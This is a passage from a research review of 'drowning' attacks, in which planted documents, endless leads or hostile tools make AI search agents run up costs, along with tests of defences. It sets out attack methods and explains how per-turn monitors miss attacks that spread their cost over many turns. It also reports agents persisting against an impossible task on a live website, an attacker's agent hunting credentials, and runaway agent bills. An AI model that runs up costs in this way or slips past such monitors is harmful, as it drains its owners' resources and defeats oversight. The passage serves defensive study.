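The experiment also does not show how long an agent would continue if the result never came, which a drowning attack would depend on. The attacker ended every run after the planned number of steps, because the aim was to increase the bill without spoiling the answer. A run of twenty or a hundred steps might cost far more, or the agent might stop before then. This would be easy to test by counting how many "in progress" replies an agent accepts before it stops.

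### Sources that always offer another lead

A tool can also prolong a search while answering every call properly. In a Forcepoint simulation, a source returned additional related topics with each answer until the agent reached the limit of 500 calls, at a simulated cost of $10.

Forcepoint chose both the limit and the price per call, so with a limit of 5,000 calls the same agent would have cost $100. Because the simulated agent follows every lead and the source never runs out of them, the agent will always use up its limit. The simulation does not measure how often a real model would follow the leads, or whether it would detect that they had stopped being useful.

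The fictitious metric that Luo and colleagues planted, described in the first section, gives some indirect evidence that models take up planted leads. In 16% to 28% of their reports, the agents rated the attacker's product the best. They had used a criterion in their research that nobody had asked about. This shows that text without any instructions can change what an agent considers worth investigating, although the effect is much smaller than making it follow 500 irrelevant topics.

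Defenders use endless leads against hostile agents. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, described earlier, does this to crawlers. Mantis, presented by Dario Pasquini and colleagues in 2024, does it to AI agents that try to break into computers. One of its decoys is a fake file system in which folders lead to more folders, so that an intruding agent wastes time and tokens exploring it.

Trapping an intruding agent with decoys is easier than drowning a company's search agent. The defender controls the whole server and can generate new folders whenever the intruder requests them. No honest user needs the fake files, so they do not have to look useful to anyone else. An intruding agent also normally has to explore an unfamiliar system, while a search agent can compare each result with the question it was given. Even if decoys work, a planted document might therefore not hold a search agent for as long.

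### Comparing the increases

The studies measure different things, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. The table lists what each attacker had to control and what the attack increased.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What increased | Size of the increase | Search rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Mu and colleagues | Text that the agent reads, and a page that it opens | Reasoning tokens | 5 to 11 times | No |
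| Xu and colleagues | The retriever | Search rounds | 1.8 to 1.9 times with the strongest version | Yes |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | A forged page among the search results | Refusals to answer | To 12–82% of questions | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | The tool server | Output tokens | Median 244 times, maximum 658 times | No; the attack used six tool calls |
| Forcepoint's simulation | A source of related topics | Tool calls | To 500, the most the simulation allowed | Only as simulated calls |

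Studies that count text report the largest factors of increase, and the study that counts searches reports the smallest. Li and Wang's experiment in the previous section fits this pattern, with one to three extra tool calls per question. The average increase has been small where researchers counted steps and left the agent free to stop. These studies used short questions with known answers, which give an agent little to search for once it has a plausible result.

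A modest increase can still matter. Gu and colleagues point out that the same amplification can be harmless in one system and cause a failure in another. This depends on how much spare capacity the system has, whether delays build up, and what happens when an answer arrives late. A person waiting for a report may not notice that an agent took four rounds instead of two, but the extra rounds could make the agent miss its deadline if another program needs a reply within ten seconds.

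The survey by Luo and colleagues codes availability and cost as one of six possible goals of an attack. It describes Agent-Fence, a study that tested 14 classes of attack on eight types of agent and found "wallet draining" to be among those with the highest risk. Wallet draining is a broader category than drowning, because long answers and expensive tools can also run up a bill, so the ranking does not measure how much the agents searched.

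## Reports from deployed systems and the judgement of practitioners

Forcepoint said in September 2026 that it had not yet seen a real case of the fan-out attack it had simulated. It told SC Media that in such an attack, a research plugin might open a poisoned blog post with a long list of fake related articles and spend an hour following them. Forcepoint sells security products and had good reason to publicise a real case, so its statement is some evidence that these attacks were not yet happening, although one company sees only part of what happens.

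According to reports, some agents ran up large bills by accident, and others kept trying for hours to reach a goal. Unlike the simulation, these cases involve real models, but nobody was trying to exhaust the agent in any of them.

### Large bills without an attacker

The runaway accounting agent from the first section cost roughly $3.30 for each of its 15,000 calls. The 50-round search in the theory section costs 20 cents per round, and at that rate 15,000 rounds would cost $3,000 instead of $50,000. The accounting agent's bill was so large partly because each call was expensive. A search agent would usually have to run much longer to cost as much, unless it ran many searches at once.

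Companies that sell remedies describe such loops as a common problem. Portal26, a start-up whose product sets token budgets for agents, argues that agents can run up surprise bills by falling into loops, querying systems too often or expanding a task beyond its original scope (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A drowning attack tries to cause the last two, but Portal26 argues only that they can happen, which gives no idea how often they do. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Damage includes much more than overspending, so the total isn't a count of runaway bills.

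Some agents keep running after they have finished their task. In *Tasks run forever, after finishing the whole purpose for them*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, one reply advises users to tell a coding agent exactly what result should make it stop, and to limit each subtask to five minutes. The *LoopTrap* attacks deliberately cause a similar failure. The thread's advice concerns agents that wait for other programs or start timers, which wastes time but need not use many tokens.

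### Forty agents and an impossible task

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, asked agents to retrieve the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The instructions told the agents never to stop or give up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Trajectory Labs wanted to find out whether the agents would take unauthorised actions once ordinary methods failed. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* traces the news coverage to a BleepingComputer article of 16 November, which drew on accounts that both organisations had published.

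On 20 October about 40 agents began looking for the answers on Epoch AI's live website. Epoch AI noticed them and opened a channel for them to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that within three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to one planted address and 487 messages to the staff. That is about 910 requests per agent, or one every 12 seconds. In later tests, which Epoch AI had agreed to, agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the address. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI has not independently confirmed.

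The task resembles the worst case in the stopping model, in which the searcher is certain that an item exists when it doesn't. But the agents had also been told to continue, and the figures don't separate the effect of that order from that of the missing answers. Without the order, they might have reported after ten minutes that they could find no such problems.

A malicious user could type a similar order into a search agent, but a filter could easily recognise it. *Sponge Tool Attack* avoided blunt commands for that reason. An attacker who plants the order in a document must also get the agent to obey an order that did not come from its user.

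The planted address may have prolonged the run. If its replies looked like progress, it worked much like the decoys that defenders use against intruding agents. But Epoch AI's staff were watching the agents, not trying to increase Trajectory Labs' bill, and the number of requests is not enough to work out what the run cost.

### Why a request is not a search round

Agents can also send very large numbers of requests to answer an ordinary question. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June 2026. The agents were apparently working on a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying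 in 2017–18.

The answer requires eight figures, two for each state. Requests to the site identify years, measures and states by code numbers, and the agents often tried different numbers to find out what they meant. An agent that knew the codes could have finished in a few steps. This is an example, on a public website, of the poor cataloguing described in the first section.

The total is weak evidence of how persistent any one agent was, because the number of agents is unknown. AI companies often run the same question many times when they train or test a model. If there were 200 agents, each sent about 1,000 requests, which is a lot for eight figures, but 10,000 agents would have sent only about 20 each, which is reasonable for someone who has to work out the codes first.

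A single decision by the model can also produce several requests. Cable and colleagues list ten requests with unusual state codes, and the web archive through which the agents sent them recorded the times. Six arrived within nine seconds and, after a 21-second pause, the other four arrived within seven seconds. This pattern would fit an agent that writes a short program to send a batch of requests, reads the replies and then writes another program. If so, the ten requests took two search rounds, and the model processed far less text than it would have in ten rounds. The 36,411 requests in the Trajectory Labs case may also reflect far fewer decisions to continue.

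### A worker that returned to its dead ends

A case from Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, provides something closer to a count of those decisions. An attacker used an agent that was not Perplexity's own to look for credentials in Perplexity's systems. Perplexity reconstructed the agent's work from files that the attacker had left exposed on a server.

According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, one worker agent in one campaign created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours, or about one every four minutes, and ran up to 14 of them at a time. Each time it created a task, the agent chose something further to try, so the number of tasks is better evidence of persistence than the 48,000 requests the operation sent to Perplexity during one 13-minute burst.

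The attacker's software recorded what the agents learned and used those records to assign more work. Perplexity found 37 conclusions in which the agent had marked a line of attack as a dead end. Later tasks used 19 of them as the starting point for something new. The theory section suggested that a short record of failed searches would help an agent stop, but in this case a record existed and the agent still followed up on about half of the failures.

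Returning to a dead end is different from repeating a search. An analyst who finds an empty folder might reasonably go back to it after learning that the supplier once used another name. The agent also found working credentials at two other companies. Software that gave up after the first few failures would be of little use for breaking into systems.

The agent's guesses at file names show why a check for repetition might not stop a long search. Over 14 hours, it made 3,681 failed lookups in Amazon's cloud storage using more than 3,300 different names, so at most about a tenth repeated an earlier name. Each failure ruled out only one of many possible names, so it did little to weaken the belief that a useful file existed somewhere.

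Perplexity warns that some of the campaign files were incomplete and that agents can misread replies or exaggerate their progress. More importantly, the attacker wanted a persistent agent and chose software designed for break-ins, which makes the case hard to apply to company search. Trajectory Labs also asked for persistence. Both cases make it plausible that a capable agent will continue for hours when its goal seems to require it, but neither tested whether an outsider could give an ordinary search agent such a goal.

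### How much weight OWASP's ranking can bear

Experts increasingly treat excessive resource use as a serious risk. OWASP ranked unbounded consumption tenth in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications and sixth in its 2026 list. SC Media attributes changes in the new list partly to the growing use of agents and RAG.

According to Respan, a community vote counted for three quarters of OWASP's ranking and a record of incidents, used for the first time in 2026, for one quarter. The record contains 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and 6,639 of these incidents had enough detail to classify. With these weights, a category could rank high because voters worried about it, even if the record contained few incidents in that category.

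The vote and the incidents did not always agree. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's statement that the two "parted ways in specific, useful places". A combined rank hides such disagreements, so sixth place could mean that recorded cases of unbounded consumption became more common, that voters became more worried, or both.

Incident records are also a poor source of evidence on drowning attacks. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular software products. An agent that follows a planted lead may be working as its maker intended, so there might be no flaw to list, and a company that pays an unexpected bill has no reason to submit a report.

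Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the category's rise from tenth to sixth as dramatic, but ranks do not measure the size of a risk. A risk can move up because voters worry less about others, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in the same edition. The category's scope has also changed. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition widened an earlier entry on denial of service to include denial of wallet. That earlier entry was fourth in OWASP's first list, in 2023, so the category fell from fourth to tenth before rising to sixth.

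Voters may not have had drowning attacks in mind, because unbounded consumption also covers floods of requests sent with a stolen key, prompts that prolong a model's reasoning, and model extraction, which means sending a model enormous numbers of queries and training a new model on the answers. SC Media notes that Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI companies of model extraction. The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that practitioners want limits on what AI applications can consume, but very weak evidence of how often anyone uses drowning attacks against search agents.

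### Why attacks might go unseen

A drowning attack leaves few of the traces that security staff look for. The attacker steals nothing, every request can look normal, and the agent may still answer correctly. Agents usually did so when Zhou and colleagues' malicious tool delayed its results. Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint says that security teams rarely watch cloud bills, and finance departments rarely review prompts or the design of agents. When security teams search their logs, they look for stolen data or injected commands, and the results do not include costs.

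Small attacks would be hard to detect even from the bill. If a company spends $50,000 a month on its search agent, a hundred attacked runs at $10 each would add 2%, which is probably less than the normal monthly variation.

An owner who notices a long run may also mistake it for a fault. Trajectory Labs discovered what its agents had done on 20 October by rereading their transcripts, and it told Epoch AI the next morning. A company that tests the safety of agents has good reason to read transcripts, but other companies may not read theirs when a question costs $10 instead of ten cents, especially if the answer is correct.

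HiddenLayer reports that 31% of organisations can't determine whether they have experienced a breach involving an agent. The company sells security for AI systems and benefits from alarm about such breaches, so the figure needs some caution. A drowning attack is less obvious than a breach because the agent may have used only its normal permissions, whereas a breach involves access that somebody should not have had.

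Public catalogues can miss these attacks too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An agent that keeps searching because it believes a planted document is still trying to do what its user asked, so the attack would not qualify for the list.

These reasons explain the lack of reports of small attacks better than the lack of reports of large ones. A company would notice if it ran up a $50,000 bill in an hour or if its agent stopped working for everyone. It might still fail to identify the cause or decide not to publish it, but an attacker who wants to do serious financial harm can't rely on the victim overlooking the damage.

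### What an attacker would gain

Such attacks seem possible. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in a live laboratory environment, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had email, file systems and command-line access. The researchers observed uncontrolled resource consumption and denial-of-service conditions, among other failures. The study used general-purpose agents and did not test searching separately, but it suggests that reports are lacking more because attackers have little motive or attacks go undetected than because agents can resist them.

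The motive for a drowning attack is weak, because the attack uses up the victim's money without giving it to the attacker. Someone who can plant a document in a company's document store might instead use that access to change the agent's answers or obtain confidential data, either of which could be worth money. The attacker in the Perplexity case wanted access to AI models through Amazon's cloud, and people who extract models want the models' answers. Both kinds of attacker may use a lot of somebody else's computing, but they get something in return.

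Preparing an attack can also cost more than the victim loses, as it did in the *OTora* experiments on a cheap model. A plain question avoids that expense, but the system's owner can trace the account that sent it.

The lack of profit has not prevented older denial-of-service attacks. People flood websites to extort money, hurt a competitor, make a political point or settle a grudge. They can see the result, and an extortionist can prove responsibility by stopping the attack and starting it again. Someone who plants a document usually can't tell whether any agent retrieved it, how long the agent searched or what the run cost. That makes extortion difficult and revenge less satisfying.

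A tool provider that charges by the call is an important exception, because it would profit from the extra searches. It could also see how many calls each customer made. The extra calls would appear on the invoice as normal usage, and a buyer could easily blame them on an inefficient tool. If drowning attacks are already happening unnoticed, dishonest tool providers are among the most likely sources, despite the access they need.

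A few attacks could go unreported more easily than a common practice could. Suppose victims recognise and publicly report one attack in ten, independently of each other. Twenty attacks would then produce no reports about 12% of the time, while a hundred would almost always produce at least one. If victims report only one in a hundred, a hundred attacks would produce no reports 37% of the time. The real proportion is unknown. If attackers have little to gain, that would explain why reports are scarce without assuming that victims miss nearly every attack, so it is the better explanation for now. It would become less convincing if a single search run came to cost hundreds of dollars, since a rival could then do substantial damage with one well-placed document.

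## Tests of defences: limits, filters and monitoring

The owner of a search agent can intervene at five points. A screen can reject the question, a filter can remove some of what the agent retrieves, a monitor can watch the run for unusual behaviour, a budget can end the run, and the data store can refuse or cancel resource-intensive queries. Most of the defences researchers have tested target long output or oversized inputs, so good results don't show that they would end a long search.

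| Defence | Hostile question | Planted document | Hostile tool reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the question | Yes, if the screen recognises it | No | No |
| Filtering retrieved content | No | Partly | Only if the filter also checks tool replies |
| Watching the run | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Budget outside the model | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Limits in the data store | Limits each query | Limits each query | Only for queries to the owner's own store |

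### Screening the question

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens prompts in three stages. The first compares the meaning of a prompt with a database of known attacks and rejects anything too similar. The second looks for fragments of known attacks inside longer text. In the third, a separate language model judges whether the prompt is likely to cause excessive computation. If an attack gets through all three stages and produces very long output, the system works out which words were responsible, adds them to the database and rewrites the judging model's instructions.

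The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Language model as judge | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD did best against three of the four attacks. Against EOGen, the much simpler perplexity filter did slightly better, although Sivaroopan and colleagues claim that SHIELD scored highest on all four. The AutoDoS result matters most here because that attack's prompts are in ordinary language, as a question to a search agent would be.

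All four attacks make a model write for too long, and Sivaroopan and colleagues did not test agents that search. A question about a contract that nobody signed contains no fragment of a known attack. If the self-updating part added every question that led to a long search, the database would fill with hard questions, and the screen would start to reject legitimate questions on the same subjects.

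A legitimate prompt has to pass all three stages, which takes about 1.8 seconds, most of it spent on the language model's judgement. That delay is noticeable in a chat but hardly matters in a search that lasts several minutes. The more serious limitation is that the screen checks only the question, so it can't stop an attack that arrives later in a document or a tool's reply.

### Filtering what the agent reads

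Li, Mu and colleagues tested two defences against *OTora*, their attack that leads an agent to a page with a long reasoning problem. Both tests used the shopping agent with LLaMA-3.1-70B and 50 tasks. The first defence scored the relevance of each piece of fetched content from 0 to 1 and discarded anything below a threshold before the agent could read it.

| Threshold | Attack success | Reasoning tokens under attack | Time per attacked task | Accuracy on clean tasks |
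|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 9.7 times as many | 325 seconds | 95% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 8.9 times | 290 seconds | 89% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 7.8 times | 255 seconds | 81% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 6.3 times | 205 seconds | 64% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 4.1 times | 135 seconds | 41% |

The filter removed useful pages almost as readily as hostile ones. At a threshold of 0.7, attack success fell by 39 percentage points and accuracy on clean tasks fell by 31. If one task in a thousand is an attack, the filter makes about 800 clean tasks fail for every attack it stops. It performed badly partly because Li, Mu and colleagues had tuned the hostile page to suit the agent's task. A cruder attack might score lower and be easier to remove, but they did not test one.

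A document that drowns a search agent would probably score well with the filter, because the retriever has already selected it as relevant to the query. The filter might also discard a badly labelled file that contains the answer. Discarding content could lengthen a search, since an agent that receives an empty result may treat it as a failed query and try different wording.

Filtering is better suited to attacks in which a source offers a long list of related topics. Software can compare each topic with the user's original question before the agent follows it, and drop those that are too far from it. An attacker would then have to invent leads that stay close to a question they may not know.

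Hostile tools are harder to filter. Zhou and colleagues report that standard prompt filters, and monitors that examine an agent's output or its sequence of actions, rarely flagged the tool that postponed its result. The agent was using the right tool for the right task, and its final answer was usually correct.

### Watching the run

The other defence Li, Mu and colleagues tested was a monitor that counted the reasoning tokens in each turn. They measured the mean and standard deviation of this count in honest runs, and the monitor ended a run if any turn exceeded the mean by a set number of standard deviations.

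| Allowed above the mean | Attack success | Reasoning tokens under attack | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 87% | 9.7 times as many | 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 80% | 9.6 times | 93% |
| 2 | 70% | 9.4 times | 84% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 9.2 times | 72% |
| 1 | 38% | 8.5 times | 55% |

Attacks that the monitor missed still used almost as many resources as before. OTora's instructions stay in the agent's history and spread the extra reasoning over several turns, so no single turn needs an extreme amount.

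A drowning attack would escape even more easily, because the monitor compares each turn with the threshold but never adds the turns up. Suppose an agent normally writes 300 reasoning tokens per turn and finishes in five turns. If an attack keeps it searching for 100 turns at 300 tokens each, each turn is still the normal length.

The monitor would also be more likely to end long honest searches by mistake, because every turn is another chance of a false alarm. At its most lenient setting, it ended 7% of honest shopping tasks. If those tasks took about ten turns each and the turns were independent, the same setting would end 30% of honest searches with 50 turns. It would end attacked searches of the same length just as often, so an alarm would not show whether an attack was under way.

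A better monitor for search would track behaviour across turns. *Bounded Autonomy* describes a monitor that checks recent calls, replies and changes in business records, and suspends the run after too many identical calls, repeated errors or steps without progress. This should catch an agent that keeps repeating a query, but it would be less useful against an agent that invents a new query each time, like the intruding agent in the Perplexity case. A search also changes no business records, so the owner would need another measure of progress, such as the number of new facts found, though an attacker with an endless supply of leads can provide new facts too.

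A monitor could instead check whether the agent already has its answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested this on 200 questions with Search-R1, a model trained to search. Of the model's 523 searches, 143 (27.3%) took place when it could already have answered correctly. For ten questions, the model could have answered correctly earlier but gave a wrong answer after searching further. A monitor that knew the right answers could have removed a quarter of the searches without changing the number of correct final answers.

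Those questions had answers. An unanswerable question would keep *LENS* (2026), a system for exploring raw documents without an index, searching until its budget ran out. *LENS* divides a question into the facts it requires and stops before the budget runs out only if it is sufficiently sure where to find each one, which it can never be if one of the facts exists nowhere.

### Setting a budget

A budget works without recognising the attack, so it limits the damage from all three attacker positions. The hard part is setting it high enough for legitimate tasks.

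Forcepoint's capped assistant stopped after one call. Its limits included a circuit breaker, software that ends the run when it detects too many new tasks. SC Media's account does not report how the assistant handled a legitimate question, so it is unclear how often the breaker would interrupt normal work.

A breaker that reacts to the number of leads in the first reply would block much ordinary research. The analyst's first query in the sales example returned eleven tables, and a scientific review may cite 200 papers. An agent normally follows only a few of these leads, so the breaker should count the searches the agent starts instead of the leads a source offers. A depth limit alone is not enough either, because an agent that follows 100 leads from every result will run 10,101 searches within two levels below the first search.

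Owners can use records of honest runs to set a limit. If these runs average 8 rounds with a standard deviation of 4, a cap at the mean plus three standard deviations is 20 rounds. If run lengths followed a bell curve, only about one honest run in 740 would exceed the cap. Run lengths are more likely to be skewed, with many short runs and a few very long ones. A log-normal distribution, a common model for such data, would put 1.5% of honest runs over the cap, and the most unfavourable distribution would put 10% over it.

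The cap allows an attacked run 20 rounds, 2.5 times the average of 8. Under the theory section's cost formula, this raises input tokens from 128,000 to 800,000, a factor of 6.25. Those figures assume ordinary search results of 4,000 tokens each. An attacker who pads each result to 40,000 tokens could make the same 20 rounds use 7.6 million. A separate cap of 800,000 input tokens would allow 20 ordinary rounds but stop the padded run after six.

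Some researchers limit only the number of searches. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains an agent to work within an assigned number of search calls, because each call costs far more than the equivalent amount of reasoning and the returned documents make up most of the tokens. This is reasonable when documents are of normal length, but an attacker who controls the documents can make them longer.

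A low cap on searches may reduce accuracy only slightly for simple questions. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, the model answered 18.5% of questions correctly without searching, 43% with two searches and 47% with four. When the model decided when to stop, it made 2.6 searches on average and answered 46.5% correctly. A company's harder questions would probably need a higher cap.

#### Why the limit belongs outside the model

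Writing a budget into the agent's instructions is easier than enforcing it with software. But Li, Huang and colleagues point out that a rule in a prompt fails all three classic requirements for a security control: nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and somebody can verify that it works.

Even without an attacker, telling an agent its search budget can make it keep searching until the budget runs out. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compared stating a budget with enforcing a stopping rule in software. When told their budget, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters tended to answer at the deadline, whatever it was. Under the enforced rule, they answered at the same point whichever of two budgets they had. Several models were at least as accurate with the stated budget. If a company's agent behaved the same way, a stated budget of 20 rounds could turn an ordinary 8-round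 search into a 20-round one.

#### Letting progress earn a larger budget

A fixed cap cuts off a productive long search at the same point as a drowned one. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a budget that could grow if the agent made progress. They studied a hostile tool that returns padded text with a request for another call, so the agent's owner pays for the same padding again at every later step.

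The defence acts before a tool's reply goes back into the model. It limits the size of the input, how quickly the input grows, the number of further calls, and total spending. In a replay of recorded runs, it contained all 41 attacks that relied on repeated calls. A replay is a favourable test because recorded attacks can't adapt to the new limits. In a live test of 24 tasks on Mistral Small 4, 22 tasks succeeded under the progress-based budget and 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10.

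One attacked session used 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio a cost amplification factor, but it compares a session with its own first call, not with the same task run without an attack, so any long run would have a high ratio. The 100-round search in the theory section would have a ratio of 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to shorten the history. Keeping all earlier replies in full raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. With the replies deleted, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When software instead compressed the replies by fixed rules, the agent completed 10 or 11, depending on the model provider.

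A progress-based budget suits search only if the owner can measure progress in a way that an attacker can't fake. A document that mentions a fuller register of contracts in another folder looks like progress to the agent, and may to the monitoring software too.

Few public tools have limits of this kind. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP tool servers and related software and found a visible safeguard in 71 of them, or less than 2%. But they argue that the limits belong in the software that runs the agent, so the scan is weak evidence of how many agents have them.

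### A separate budget for each subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* describes a stricter system, in which trusted software outside the model divides a task into a fixed set of subtasks. For a refund, these might be finding the order, checking the return policy and making the payment. The agent decides how to do each subtask but cannot add new ones. It can start one only after the software has checked the company's own records, rather than relying on a tool's report of success, to confirm that the earlier subtasks are complete.

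Each subtask receives its token allowance only once, and retrying or renaming the subtask does not increase it. The software calculates the allowance from benign training runs by taking the 95th percentile of demand, then adding a correction for past underestimates and a 2% margin. Before each model call, it reserves the maximum number of tokens the call could use, so that a long final reply cannot push the total over the cap. It returns any unused tokens after the call.

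If a subtask runs out of tokens or the monitor suspends it, the agent can try to recover by starting again from verified facts, without the suspicious content. These attempts draw on a reserve of 10% of the run's total tokens. The agent can try at most three times per run, and nothing refills the reserve.

The experiments used 127 customer-service tasks and the three attacks from the first section. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but none of the new controls. The table shows each attack at its strongest level, with the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

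| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Effect of the controls on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | No change |
| Four long messages that stay in the input | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One tool reply with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The controls saved 77% of the tokens under the padding attack but only 5% under the false timeouts, which are the closest of the three to a drowning attack because they make the agent repeat its steps. There was also less to save under the false timeouts, since four errors raised the unprotected agent's token use by only 22%. The experiment did not test longer series, although an attacker who controlled the tool would have no reason to stop at four. The total cap would eventually end such a run, but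 these results do not show how many tokens the agent would have used by then.

On honest tasks, the controls did not reduce overall success and barely changed token use. With Qwen, success stayed at 76% and token use rose by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Changes in success on individual subjects ranged from a 5-point drop to a 10-point rise, but some subjects had only 20 test tasks, so a single task could account for a 5-point difference.

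Only part of this design would work for a search agent. One-time budgets and advance reservations work for any task. The completion checks suit tasks that leave a trace in the company's records, such as a payment, but no record can confirm that a search on an open question about the supplier contract is complete. Fixed subtasks also suit search agents poorly, since an agent often can't know its next step until it has read the last result.

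### Limits inside the data store

A cap on rounds cannot stop a single enormous query, like the one that stalled the agent LAMBDA, so the data store has to stop such queries.

One method is a timeout. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can cancel any query that runs longer than a set time. The database itself has to cancel the query, because the query keeps running if the agent merely stops waiting. *Bounded Autonomy* allows 120 seconds per tool call and also limits the size of the result. It permits up to 400 tool calls, which could take more than 13 hours at 120 seconds each, so it ends the whole run after 35 minutes.

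The other method is a cap on the data that a query can read. Google's BigQuery estimates this amount before running a query and can refuse one above the owner's limit without charging for it. Like the timeout, this cap needs a matching limit on the total for the run. If reading a terabyte costs $6, a cap of 100 gigabytes limits each query to 60 cents, but 20 queries can still cost $12.

The store or the tool in front of it can also reject unreasonable values. *Preventing multimodal cross domain resource abuse in MCP tools* gives the example of a dating tool that receives a very large search radius, which strains the server behind it. In a data lake, the equivalent might be a date range that covers every year on record.

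If the agent receives only "timeout" when a query is refused, it may assume a temporary fault and run the query again, as it does under the false-error attack. If it is told that the query would read too much data and must be narrowed, it has a reason not to repeat the query unchanged.

These limits apply to every query the agent sends to the owner's store, whoever caused it. They do not cover queries to the open web or to outside tools. A drowning attack made of small, fast queries would also stay within all the limits.

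### What the agent does at the limit

When the budget runs out, the agent can give a partial answer, ask for approval to continue, or refuse.

A partial answer is usually the most useful, as long as it describes the search. For the supplier contract, the agent could report that it searched 400 of the store's two million files, all from the legal and purchasing folders, found nothing, and could not read scanned pages. The analyst would then know that the contract might still exist and where to look next.

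Existing systems tend to give less information. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) instructs the model to stop calling tools and answer in one short line from the evidence it has. The instruction forbids speculation, but one line leaves little room to mention what the agent did not search. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) also forces an answer if the agent has found none when its budget runs low, using the most promising unfinished line of search. Forcing an answer makes sense on a benchmark where a blank scores no better than a mistake, but in a company, a confident claim that a contract does not exist could be worse than no answer.

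The agent in *Spend Less, Reason Better* also generally keeps searching until its budget is gone, even after it has found an answer. An attack could add little to the cost of such a run, but only because the owner already pays close to the maximum for every ordinary question.

The agent must save enough of its budget to write the answer. With the token sizes used above, 19 searches use 722,000 input tokens. The final call has to include all their results, so it needs another 78,000, bringing the total to exactly 800,000. An agent that made a twentieth search would have no tokens left to write its answer.

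Asking the user for approval works well when the user is honest and present. The request should show how much the run has cost, what it has found and what the agent would do next, so that the user can notice when the search has strayed from the task. Asking the user fails when the user is the attacker, unless the extra money comes from the user's own allowance or somebody else has to approve it. It also fails when nobody is there to answer, as with runs that start automatically overnight.

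A refusal is appropriate when another program will act on the answer and can't check whether it is complete. Even then, the agent should keep a record of its searches so that they don't have to be repeated when the next person asks.

### Shared budgets and denied answers

An agent that can start copies of itself can get around a limit set on each copy. In the theory section's fan-out example, an agent made 781 searches. If each search went to a separate copy with its own limit of 20 rounds, the copies could make 15,620 searches while each stayed within its limit. All copies working on one question therefore need to share one budget.

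They also have to reserve tokens before spending them, as in *Bounded Autonomy*. Otherwise ten copies could check the balance at the same moment, each find 100,000 tokens left, and each start a call that uses 80,000, for a total of 800,000.

When users share a budget, an attacker can use it up for everyone. Suppose a department has $500 a day for its agent and input tokens cost $2 per million. An attacked run that uses 800,000 input tokens costs $1.60, so 313 such runs would leave everyone without service until the next day. With a personal limit of $20 a day, an attacker who types the questions would need 25 accounts to do the same.

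Per-user limits help less against a planted document, because it uses up the allowance of everyone whose search retrieves it. Forcepoint recommends tracking costs by user, key and tool, according to SC Media. Owners of search agents could also track them by document. A file that appears in most of the runs that reach their limit, but in few others, is worth inspecting even if it contains no suspicious instructions.

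Any limit gives an attacker a way to deny answers by pushing a run until it reaches that limit. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the protected agent completed only 21% to 31% of attacked tasks without the recovery reserve, depending on the type of attack, and 55% to 64% with it. The agent without any of these controls completed 57% under the strongest version of the long-message attack, so adding strict limits without a means of recovery could make an agent easier to disable.

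A search agent could recover in a similar way by using a small reserve of resources to run the question once more, without the source that led to most of the extra searches. This would let the user get an answer despite a hostile source. The second answer may lack something important if the source was honest, so the agent should name the source it left out and let the user decide whether to read it.
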